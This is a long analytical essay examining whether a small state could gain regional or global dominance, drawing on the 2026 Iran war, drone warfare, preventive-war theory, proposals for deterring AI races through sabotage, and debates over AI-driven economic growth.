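A ceasefire in April halted the main fighting, but a later agreement to end the war collapsed in July. As the war entered its tenth month, Iran still kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reported that Iranian consumer prices had risen 85.8 per cent in a year, yet Iran would not let UN inspectors into its damaged nuclear sites until the war ended and refused to discuss sending its enriched uranium abroad. Russell had expected Stalin to give way to a similar demand. On 4 December the head of Iran's security council said the strait would stay closed until the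 United States met all seven of Iran's conditions (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

### Is Israel a regional hegemon?

The case that Israel already dominates the Middle East rests mainly on what it can destroy. The Cairo Review's *Beyond Its Wildest Dreams*, which condemns Israel's methods, argues that the elimination of Hezbollah, Assad and Iran as rivals has made Israel "the dominant hegemon". JISS, an Israeli security institute, notes that politicians and experts increasingly call the country a regional power, and says its victories undoubtedly improved its security and standing. Some of Israel's neighbours fear this change. The Emirati researcher Mohammed Baharoon, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, wrote in August 2025 that people in the Gulf had concluded that Israel wanted "dominance" and no longer just deterrence.

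"Elimination" is too strong a word for opponents who were still fighting in 2026. Critics also object that destroying a neighbour's forces does not make the neighbour obey. In *Israel Can’t Be a Hegemon* (Walt, 2025), written during the first war with Iran, Stephen Walt of Harvard judged Israel's bid for dominance unlikely to succeed. Saghieh, in *Whether Israel Becomes a Hegemon or Not*, agrees that a state can't build hegemony on military force alone, and thinks Israel's brutality in Gaza has made it harder for Israel to win acceptance. The political scientist Marc Lynch, in *Is Israel really the Middle East's hegemon?*, adds that even with American help, Israel could not stop missile attacks by the Houthis, a movement that controls much of Yemen.

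Lynch also in effect calls dependence on American weapons "not very hegemonic", and events in Qatar support him. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders in the Qatari capital, Doha, after giving Washington little notice. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, reported that Trump said the strike did not "advance America's goals". Later that month Netanyahu telephoned Qatar's prime minister from the White House to apologise. Eight days after the strike, Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. The two countries had been negotiating for some time, so the strike cannot be the only reason for the pact, but it looks like balancing.

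Fear of Iran has the opposite effect. Iran fired on its Arab neighbours throughout the spring of 2026, and several of them struck back. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* suggests that the Gulf states may now move closer to the United States and Israel. That would give Israel useful partners, but they could leave once the danger passed.

The two camps agree on most of the facts but differ over whether to call Israel a hegemon. Israel can bomb almost any target in the region, has taken land from weaker neighbours and has so far kept Iran from building a nuclear weapon. But it is not a hegemon even in Lebanon, and winning more battles of this kind is unlikely to make it one in the region, because it would still face Turkey, a NATO member with more than twice its economic output. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects rivalry to continue, since no Middle Eastern state is strong enough to dominate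 the others.

### Drones in Azerbaijan and Ukraine

Israel's superiority has depended on expensive aircraft and decades of training. Drones are cheaper, and Azerbaijan, also a small state, has used them to conquer territory. In autumn 2020 it fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. It flew old, unmanned biplanes to expose Armenian air defences, then attacked the defences with Turkish and Israeli drones. *Are New and Emerging Technologies Game-Changers for Smaller Powers?* (Claesson and Carlander, 2021) describes how the Turkish drones destroyed tanks and armoured vehicles and left the Armenians unable to respond. Azerbaijan regained much of the land it had lost in the 1990s, and took the rest in a one-day offensive in 2023.

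Claesson and Carlander note that the two armed forces were about equal in numbers. But Azerbaijan has over three times Armenia's population and had a much larger military budget. Its infantry also had to climb to the hilltop town of Shusha and capture it on foot. So this war shows that bought drones can help a richer small state beat a poorer one with outdated defences, but not that they can help it dominate a larger rival.

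Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population and a tenth of its economic output. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, reports in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Ukraine makes four million drones a year and that drones now cause most Russian casualties. Drones are constantly overhead, so neither side can easily gather troops for an attack. At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy but sank 13 Russian ships in two years with missiles and explosive boats costing around $300,000 each.

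Ukraine has used these weapons very effectively to resist but has had much less success at recovering land. Russia still occupied about a fifth of the country at the end of 2025. Russia also copied weapons that worked. It took Iran's design for a long-range attack drone and announced a goal of making up to 1,000 a day. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that when two technologically equal sides fight for survival, the war escalates until only large numbers of people can settle it. That would favour the larger state.

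### Iran's drones and missiles

Iran is not small by population, but its economy is dwarfed by the American one, which is about 85 times larger. By Scharre's count, American forces made over 13,000 strikes in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, and Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iran's attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members.

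Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, call this kind of fighting "precise mass", meaning the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs 20,000 to 50,000 dollars and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. A Patriot interceptor costs about 4 million dollars. At 35,000 dollars each, Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost about 154 million dollars, while firing one Patriot at each would have cost 17.6 billion. The defenders used cheaper weapons against many of the drones, so they spent less than that.

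Even the higher figure equals only about 0.06 per cent of America's annual output. The drones would have cost Iran about 0.04 per cent of its own, so the burden is nearly even. Production limited the United States more than cost did. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, and making 4,400 at that rate would take more than seven years. Scharre says the United States used roughly half its Patriots in the war.

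Iran's lead in cheap drones did not last either. American engineers took the Shahed apart and built their own version, called LUCAS, in 18 months, and American forces used it in the first wave of attacks on Iran. Horowitz and Kahn think that if the strongest countries invest in this kind of drone, it could benefit them as much as weaker ones.

The weapons did give Iran a hold over the Strait of Hormuz. In the first days of the April ceasefire, only about a dozen ships were known to have passed through, compared with well over 100 a day in peacetime. Iran's missiles and mines let it interfere with other countries' trade, as Portugal's fortress there had let Portugal do in the sixteenth century. Lamson regards the strait as an important source of leverage but rejects the political scientist Robert Pape's claim that it is making Iran a fourth centre of world power. By December this leverage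 had not made the United States accept Iran's terms, and the American blockade was hurting Iran badly.

### Do cheap precision weapons favour defence?

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, predicted in RSIS's *Defence Dominance* (2021) that new weapons would help small states deter large ones. Commercial satellites can now photograph most of the planet every day, and some can locate radio transmitters. An attacking army has to move, which gives away its position. Defenders can stay still, keep their radios quiet and hide missiles in ordinary shipping containers until they fire. They can also produce weapons cheaply. Hammes estimated that a factory with 100 modern 3D printers could make 10,000 small drones a day.

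The ground war in Ukraine fits this prediction well, but other recent fighting does not fit it as well. In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones helped the attacker. Concealment can help attackers too, as when Ukraine hid drones in lorries inside Russia and hit bombers at several air bases in June 2025. Israel and the United States also found and killed many of Iran's leaders and destroyed many of its launchers, though Iran had long prepared to disperse them. The biggest problem for Hammes's argument is that Iran's arsenal did not deter either war. A cheap weapon deters only if the attacker believes beforehand that it will do serious damage, and Hammes's defenders are supposed to stay hidden, which makes it harder to convince an attacker of this.

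His argument, however, is about resistance, and the record since 2021 supports that argument better than it supports any claim that cheap weapons let small states rule.

Scharre argues more broadly that the United States has lost the kind of technological lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons. He thinks it cannot gain a similar lead in drones or AI, because civilian firms develop much of the technology and it spreads quickly. The Iran war only partly supports this. The United States was vastly stronger and could not stop Iran from hitting back, but its aircraft still struck Iran thousands of times with few American deaths.

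If Scharre is right, a small state would struggle even more to keep such a lead. He expects success to depend on how quickly armed forces adopt new technology. He cites Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the opponents were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Kokotajlo thought even a great power would have needed a lead of thirty years.

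## Could rivals stop a small state that was pulling ahead?

Rivals can attack a small state with a promising technology, cut off its supplies or damage its laboratories while it is still weak. They do not have to wait until they can adopt the technology themselves. If they expect the state to dominate them later, they have a strong reason to act early, even if it promises not to.

### Why a promise would not be enough

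A rising state has a commitment problem because it cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would prefer a reliable guarantee to war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. A rival that is stronger for now will accept peace only if it expects to get at least as much as it could secure by fighting. If the rising state cannot hand over that much at once, it has to promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. If the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more from one period to the next than both sides together save by not fighting, no peaceful bargain can hold and the rival attacks.

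Suppose a large state and a small one share a trade route that earns 10 billion dollars a year for the next ten years. The small state will have a powerful new weapon in a year. A war costs each side 15 billion dollars, and the winner takes the whole route. The table gives amounts in billions.

| | War this year | War next year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the route in the years left | 100 | 90 |
| Small state's chance of winning | 20% | 90% |
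| Small state's expected gain, after costs | 5 | 66 |
| Large state's expected gain, after costs | 65 | −6 |

If the two stay at peace this year, the small state will accept no less than 66 billion next year, because it could get that much by fighting. Peace would therefore give the large state at most 34 billion, with 10 billion from this year and 24 billion from later years, while it can expect 65 billion from attacking now. A deal that gave the large state 80 billion and the small state 20 billion would leave each of them 15 billion better off than a war, but the small state would have no reason to keep to it after the first year.

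In Powell's terms, the amount the small state can secure rises by 61 billion, while peace saves only 30 billion. If the weapon raised its chance of winning to 40 per cent instead of 90, the increase would be 16 billion and the two could reach a bargain. A bargain is possible as long as the chance stays below about 56 per cent. The two governments could also keep adjusting the terms if the chance rose to 90 per cent in even steps over nine years, because each year's increase would be well below 30 billion.

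A small state on its way to hegemony would cause about the largest shift in the balance of power possible, because it starts with so little. Ordinary economic growth almost never produces such a shift. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. If Israel's economy grew by 10 per cent a year and the American one by 2 per cent, Israel would still need more than 50 years to draw level. A decisive weapon might change the balance in one year, which makes it attractive to the small state but also gives rivals a reason to attack early.

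Powell describes a second route to war, in which a government weighs the spending needed to deter an opponent against the losses it expects from a war to eliminate the threat. This puts a small state at risk, because a great power that expected to defeat it in a few weeks might prefer war to decades of extra military spending.

Britain took Denmark's fleet in 1807 because of how it might later be used. Denmark was neutral in the war against Napoleon, but British ministers feared that he would seize its large navy. They demanded that the Danes hand over the fleet until the war ended. When the Danes refused, a British force bombarded Copenhagen for three nights and captured most of the ships. The British were worried about France more than about Denmark, and the attack drove Denmark into an alliance with Napoleon.

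### Hidden programmes and the attack on Osirak

The large state in the example knows what its neighbour is building and when the weapon will be ready. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that such perfect knowledge would keep the peace. Most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If its rivals could see the investment and would attack in response, the government would gain nothing from it and so would not start.

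The danger comes from investments that rivals may fail to detect. A government may hope to finish its weapon before anyone finds out. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. A reply on the academic blog Duck of Minerva stresses the delay between starting a programme and gaining power from it, when rivals can act. The debate was partly about the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States justified that war mainly by Iraq's supposed weapons programmes, but inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles of such weapons. Iraq had been unable to convince the Americans that it had nothing to hide.

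An earlier attack on Iraq did not end its nuclear work. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use it to make material for a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for most of the next decade, and foreign governments learned how far they had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

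The attack on Osirak therefore delayed Iraq's nuclear programme but made it harder to monitor. By Debs and Monteiro's argument, the delay was not worth this, because a hidden programme makes later attacks on mere suspicion more likely.

AI could make the problem of hidden programmes worse. Outsiders can recognise a reactor by its size and shape, but Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI will make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can hardly observe. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might also miss a state's use of AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collected, though they would certainly notice it building a huge missile-defence system. A small state might welcome such secrecy, but rivals that could not see into its data centres might attack because they feared the worst. An innocent state would have trouble proving them wrong.

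### Blockade, embargo, sabotage and coalitions

Rivals can do a great deal without invading, especially to a small country, which has little territory and imports much of what it uses. Singapore covers less land than New York City and generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from imported gas. It could not move its laboratories a thousand kilometres inland, as the Soviet Union moved its factories in 1941, and it would not last long if ships stopped arriving. A small state that depends on foreign chips would also have to stay on good terms with its suppliers until it no longer needed them.

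Embargoes do not always work, however. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut their links with Qatar, a country of about three million people that imported most of its food. They closed its only land border and made 13 demands, including that it shut down the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar brought in food through Turkey, Iran and Oman and kept selling gas to Asia. The four countries ended the embargo in January 2021 without getting most of what they had demanded. Qatar had powerful friends, including the United States, which has a large air base there. A state that seemed about to dominate everyone would have more trouble finding countries willing to break an embargo for it.

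An embargo can also hurry its target into war. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States until the Americans stopped the sales in the summer of 1941. Japanese planners calculated that their stocks would run out within about two years, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A small state close to a breakthrough might likewise attack with whatever it had before its supplies ran out.

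Sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it mostly delays a programme without ending it. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Iran replaced them and had many more within a few years. A delay would do more harm to a state whose whole advantage was a lead of a year or two, because its rivals could use the time to catch up.

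Finally, rivals can combine. In the middle of the eighteenth century Prussia had about four million people and perhaps the best-trained army in Europe, which it had used to take the rich province of Silesia from Austria. Austria, France, Russia and Sweden, with more than ten times as many people between them, fought Prussia in the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756. Russian and Austrian troops briefly occupied Berlin in 1760. Prussia survived through British money, skilful generalship and a good deal of luck, including a new tsar who admired its king and took Russia out of the war in 1762. Coalitions can break up, but this one kept a small state with a superior army fighting for its existence for seven years over a single province.

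North Korea is the best evidence that a small state can overcome all these obstacles. In 1994 the American government considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. An agreement to freeze the programme collapsed in the early 2000s, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 despite sanctions. Its artillery helped deter an attack, and China, its much larger neighbour, did not want the state to collapse. But North Korea was building a sixty-year-old weapon to protect itself. China would have had little reason to tolerate a programme that might one day let North Korea dictate Chinese policy.

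### A standing threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a stable system of deterrence based on the ability to sabotage a leading state, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable its AI projects. They might begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none would try. As Pruet and colleagues summarise the argument, rivals could not accept either the dominance of one state or the risk that it would lose control of its AI.

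Experts disagree widely about how likely governments are to start a preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who they say consider it very likely, at one extreme and a 2025 study by Burdette and colleagues at the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race towards AI that matches people at all mental work. They consider it particularly plausible if the leader cannot commit in advance to restraint. But they doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, and they accept that carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing.

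The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed how good an AI system must be before rivals should attack it. Pruet and colleagues consider a permanently lagging country that must either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually, the country has little reason to attack at any particular moment, because it would lose more by fighting than by waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the country has a much stronger reason to attack first. This is Powell's point about speed again, and it is a problem for the proposal because the threat is least believable when progress is slow, while rivals may not have time to carry it out when progress is fast.

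Pimpale likewise thinks that sabotaging the leader or disrupting its supplies would work only early on, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained its most capable systems. The lagging state could instead propose a treaty to limit weapons or the compute used for military research, but he notes that arms-control treaties have worked only where both sides made similar sacrifices, and a leader would have nothing to gain from this one.

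If a small state were the leader, the threat of sabotage would be largely one-sided. The United States or China can spread data centres across a continent, but a small state would have only a handful, close together. Any of several great powers could disable its programme with modest effort, and it would have to disable all of theirs to protect its lead.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

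A leading state that wanted to avoid an attack could try to show that it would not use its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this, and most of their reasoning applies to any leading state. They see two basic difficulties. A state's behaviour while others can still check its power is weak evidence of how it would act if they no longer could. Its intentions may also change, because a new government takes office or the current one finds that it could achieve dominance.

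Many gestures of goodwill fail to reassure rivals because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one has, so it would accept almost any sacrifice beforehand to look harmless. Public promises don't reassure rivals much either. Governments usually keep such promises to protect their reputation, but a bad reputation would do little harm to a state that no one could control any longer.

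Patell and Guest find it more promising for the leading state to put up something valuable that it gets back only if it keeps its word. For example, it could place assets in escrow. Norway, with fewer than six million people, has about two trillion dollars invested abroad, which other governments could in principle seize. But even that is small compared with the gains from dominating a world that produces more than 100 trillion dollars a year.

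The strongest reassurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or always refuse to use them. Nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse every time. Rivals would also have to check that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Even an AI system without dangerous abilities might make discoveries that led to new weapons, or help to build a successor without any limits.

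A small country would be easier for inspectors to search than the United States, so a small state might be able to satisfy its rivals that it had no secret data centres. But that guarantee would end its chance of hegemony, so only a state that did not want hegemony could offer it honestly.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure what will happen. A rival would have to believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that this leader will get one, and that the leader will use it against them. If the rival gave each of these an even chance, assuming the previous ones were true, it would put the overall danger at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. *Hedging for Better Bets* adds that rivals can help through limited containment short of war. This reduces what a rising state gains by pretending to be cooperative,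 so its cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions.

Most governments would find it hard to believe that a country of six million could dominate them. Their doubt may protect a small state better than any formal guarantee, but that protection ends as soon as the state begins to make threats.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

If the small state completes its breakthrough anyway, its nuclear-armed rivals will still have their weapons. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined him in the 80,000 Hours interview, think those weapons would restrain even a far richer state. In their view, disputes between nuclear powers depend less on wealth than on which side cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks, and a state cares a great deal when its territory or government is in danger.

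Winter-Levy compared the United States with two much poorer opponents. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the questions that matter most to its leaders. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success in coercing it. A small state that became very rich through AI should therefore not expect wealth alone to give it much control over other states.

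Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the communications that carry the order to launch, or build defences that stop the missiles in flight. Each has to work almost perfectly, because a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Cutting communications would not necessarily prevent a response. Britain's submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to retaliate even after the government is gone.

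Even very good weapons might not be enough to disarm a rival. Suppose the rival has 60 submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 55 per cent chance of destroying all 60. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent against each.

The attacker also could not find out beforehand whether it had reached that rate. By a standard statistical rule, it would need about 18,000 successful trials in a row to be 95 per cent confident that failures were that rare. It could not carry out even one realistic trial, because a rehearsal against a rival's actual forces would look like the start of a war. Simulations would depend on the attacker's knowledge of some of its rival's best-kept secrets. Meanwhile, the rival would be adding decoys, moving its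 launchers more often and changing its procedures. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Lalwani asked whether a president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and would risk his country on it.

Some strategists don't insist on near-certainty. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who could destroy most of an opponent's weapons might therefore make more believable threats. This argument is much weaker for a country with only three or four cities. A small state would also struggle to make such an attack with nuclear weapons. Israel, for example, has about 90 warheads, while China has more than 600 and Russia more than 4,000.

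### Could a large lead in AI defeat deterrence?

Pimpale argues that the expense of countering nuclear weapons, more than physical limits, has protected nuclear deterrence. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which measures how much one side must spend to neutralise each additional weapon the other builds. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars while the missile still cost 1 million, the defender could afford more interceptors than its rival could afford missiles.

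He expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost comes from mental work. At two American rocket companies he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration took another 21 or 22 per cent. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, undersea drones and interceptors in numbers that nobody can afford today, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices for new silos and submarines.

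These figures do not quite support the conclusion. If AI did all the research and administration at those two companies at no cost, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings on components and factory engineering, and he thinks military products have more waste to remove. But a tenfold reduction would need almost all of these savings at once, and his example assumes a hundredfold fall in the price of the interceptor. A tenfold fall would bring that price to 1 million dollars, the same as the missile's, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

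Pimpale writes about a superpower with a lead in AI, and a small state would need an even larger reduction in cost. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's. At a tenth of that price, it would cost 17.5 billion dollars a year, or about 3 per cent of Israel's output. A small country has less territory to protect, so its system might be cheaper. But it would also need satellites over every ocean and drones to follow every hostile submarine, and those costs do not shrink with the size of the country.

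Pruet and colleagues offer a different reason to doubt that deterrence will last. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. By 2040, before the last of the twelve missile submarines that the United States is now building had gone on its first patrol, the science would have advanced by a century. That would put it 50 years beyond what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's working life. Armed forces have no experience of adapting at that speed. This is only an illustration, however, and Pruet and colleagues report that informed people disagree about whether AI will speed up science much at all.

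Winter-Levy agrees that rapid progress could create dangerous periods. The outcome would depend on whether AI gave the leader new military capabilities faster than its rivals could protect their weapons. He still thinks the leader's own institutions would slow it down, since armed forces need time to test equipment and rewrite plans. The United States had a similar opportunity between the 1960s and 1980s, when it often tracked Soviet submarines well but could never find all of them at once.

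Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds reasonable arguments on both sides and no evidence yet to settle the question. He considers AI systems for particular tasks, such as detecting missile launches, not superintelligence. In his view, much depends on how confident states are in their ability to retaliate. A confident government can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, but one that doubts it could retaliate may hand more decisions to machines or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

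A small state that began to threaten its rivals' nuclear forces would therefore make those rivals more dangerous before it made them powerless. Horowitz also expects people to trust a new AI system too much at first, and considers this the most dangerous stage. The first state with a system supposedly able to locate every enemy submarine would be at that stage, and would have nobody else's experience to learn from.

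## Would advanced AI break the historical pattern?

Past monopolies ended because opponents had time to copy the weapon, counter it or join forces. Some writers on AI think opponents will not have that time again. An iron steamship or an atomic bomb helped its owner fight, but an AI system that does research could give its owner a new weapon before opponents had copied or countered the last one.

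### What advanced AI would change

The argument usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the growth of human research effort with that of AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Each year, AI developers use about 4.5 times as much computation in their largest training runs, find methods that need only a third as much computation for the same result, and improve their systems further after training. The paper puts the combined gain at more than 30-fold a year. Once AI systems do as much mental work as people, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

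*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates AI-driven progress by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, which leaves around 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first bomb test. At that pace, the American atomic monopoly would have lasted less than five months, and the United States would have gained no more from it than it did in the actual four years. But suppose American research had run ten times as fast while Soviet spies and engineers worked at their old pace. The United States would then have made 40 years of progress in those four years, and would have had the weapons of the mid-1980s by the time the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Whether AI would break the historical pattern therefore depends largely on whether it would speed up copying as much as invention.

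AI would also make a small population less of a limit on a state's power. A small country has too few engineers to build the most complex weapons, but it could run as many copies of a trained AI engineer as its computers allowed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI systems able to copy themselves could far outnumber people.

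Kokotajlo adds that secrets would be easier to keep if AI systems did the research in a data centre, because hardly anyone would know anything worth leaking. But a trained AI system is a file, so a hacker who copied it could use the system at once, given enough computers, whereas a spy who stole the plans of a stealth fighter still lacked the skills to build one. Kokotajlo expects the country with the best AI to have the best defences against hackers too.

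Aschenbrenner draws the boldest conclusion from arguments like these. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles without losing the military balance, but that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

### Growth that favours the largest economy

A country might also dominate without attacking anyone, by growing until it makes up most of the world economy. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative size, so if the American and British economies did so, the American one would still be about eight times as large in a century, as it is today.

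Davidson thinks AGI could change this once robots can also do physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The growth rate would itself rise as the economy grew. He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation is the solution of dY/dt = kY², so an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size, and an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. When t reaches 1/(kY0), the bottom of the fraction falls to zero and output becomes infinite. A real economy would run into physical limits first, so this date only marks roughly when growth would run away.

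A state with a twentieth of its rival's output takes 20 times as long to reach that date. In the table, k is set so that the larger state takes 30 years and the smaller one takes 600.

| Years | Large state's output | Small state's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 15 | 40 | 1.03 | 39 |
| 27 | 200 | 1.05 | 191 |
| 29 | 600 | 1.05 | 571 |

After 29 years the large economy has grown thirtyfold and the small one by 5 per cent. To win this contest, a small state would need a head start more than 19 times as long as the large state takes to reach runaway growth. A six-month lead would be enough only if the large state could get there in under ten days. Israel's economy is closer to a fiftieth of the American one, so the limit in its case would be less than four days. Better AI could raise the small state's k, but without a head start, k would have to be 20 times its rival's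 for the two to reach runaway growth at the same time.

Davidson had the largest economies in mind. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

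Countries that trade with one another grow together, so a leader has to outgrow whole trading blocs. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If every country had the same AI and the countries producing the other 75 per cent traded freely with one another, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be on course to outgrow the rest of the world.

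He considers it plausible that the United States will get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. (This multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, since multiplying a 25 per cent share by eight would exceed 100 per cent.) But in Maddison's estimates, Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870. Even an eightfold rise would do little for a small state, since it would take Israel from about 0.5 per cent of world output to 4 per cent.

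A small state could still belong to a winning bloc. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But Davidson points out that a bloc that leaves everyone else behind sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, so a small member would have reason to fear being left behind too.

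No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a complete break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or separate from the others gradually. A break would hurt a small state more than its trading partners, because it would lose nearly all its suppliers and each of them would lose only one modest customer.

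Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. A leader that wanted to prevent copying would have to protect its discoveries from hackers and spies, and keep foreigners from buying its robots and taking them apart. Its own companies would work against it, because they would earn most by selling abroad. In one example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside it too. For a country like Israel, more than 99 per cent of the world's workers and factories would be abroad.

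A small state might coordinate its companies more easily. Davidson doubts that the American government could restrain many competing AI firms, but a government with a single national firm could order it to sell nothing. The firm would then lose income and foreign factories, which a small country needs more than a large one does.

An economic lead might also fade once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if countries could claim space only in proportion to their economies, a small state would get a small share.

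### Could Israel outgrow the world?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overrates copying. In a discussion of the essay, he returned to his earlier argument that spying and copying would not speed up as much as research. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal rate, American engineers would still need months or years to copy a new Chinese product, which would be obsolete by the time they succeeded. He concluded that even a small nation could easily outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in an intelligence explosion and the rest of the world did not attack it or impose a very tight embargo.

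Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying too, since a copier starts with clues the inventor did not have. He also thought sales and publications spread far more technology than spies do.

Davidson assumed that rival countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or could buy access to it, while Kokotajlo assumed they would have only human engineers or AI systems six months out of date. Davidson granted that in a very fast explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that a country with the older AI might well be too slow to copy anything useful.

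Kokotajlo then applied his claim to Israel. At 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, more than the 30 years he had once thought enough for the strongest state. In his first version of the scenario, Israel had 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew it at once because he thought that advantage would let the Americans catch up quickly. His second version, which he called unlikely, assumed that Israel had superintelligence and that the United States was six months behind.

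That concession especially weakens the argument for small states, because a small state that led in AI would almost certainly have less compute than the United States. It would need a valuable discovery that a rival with ten times the compute would still take six months to find or work around.

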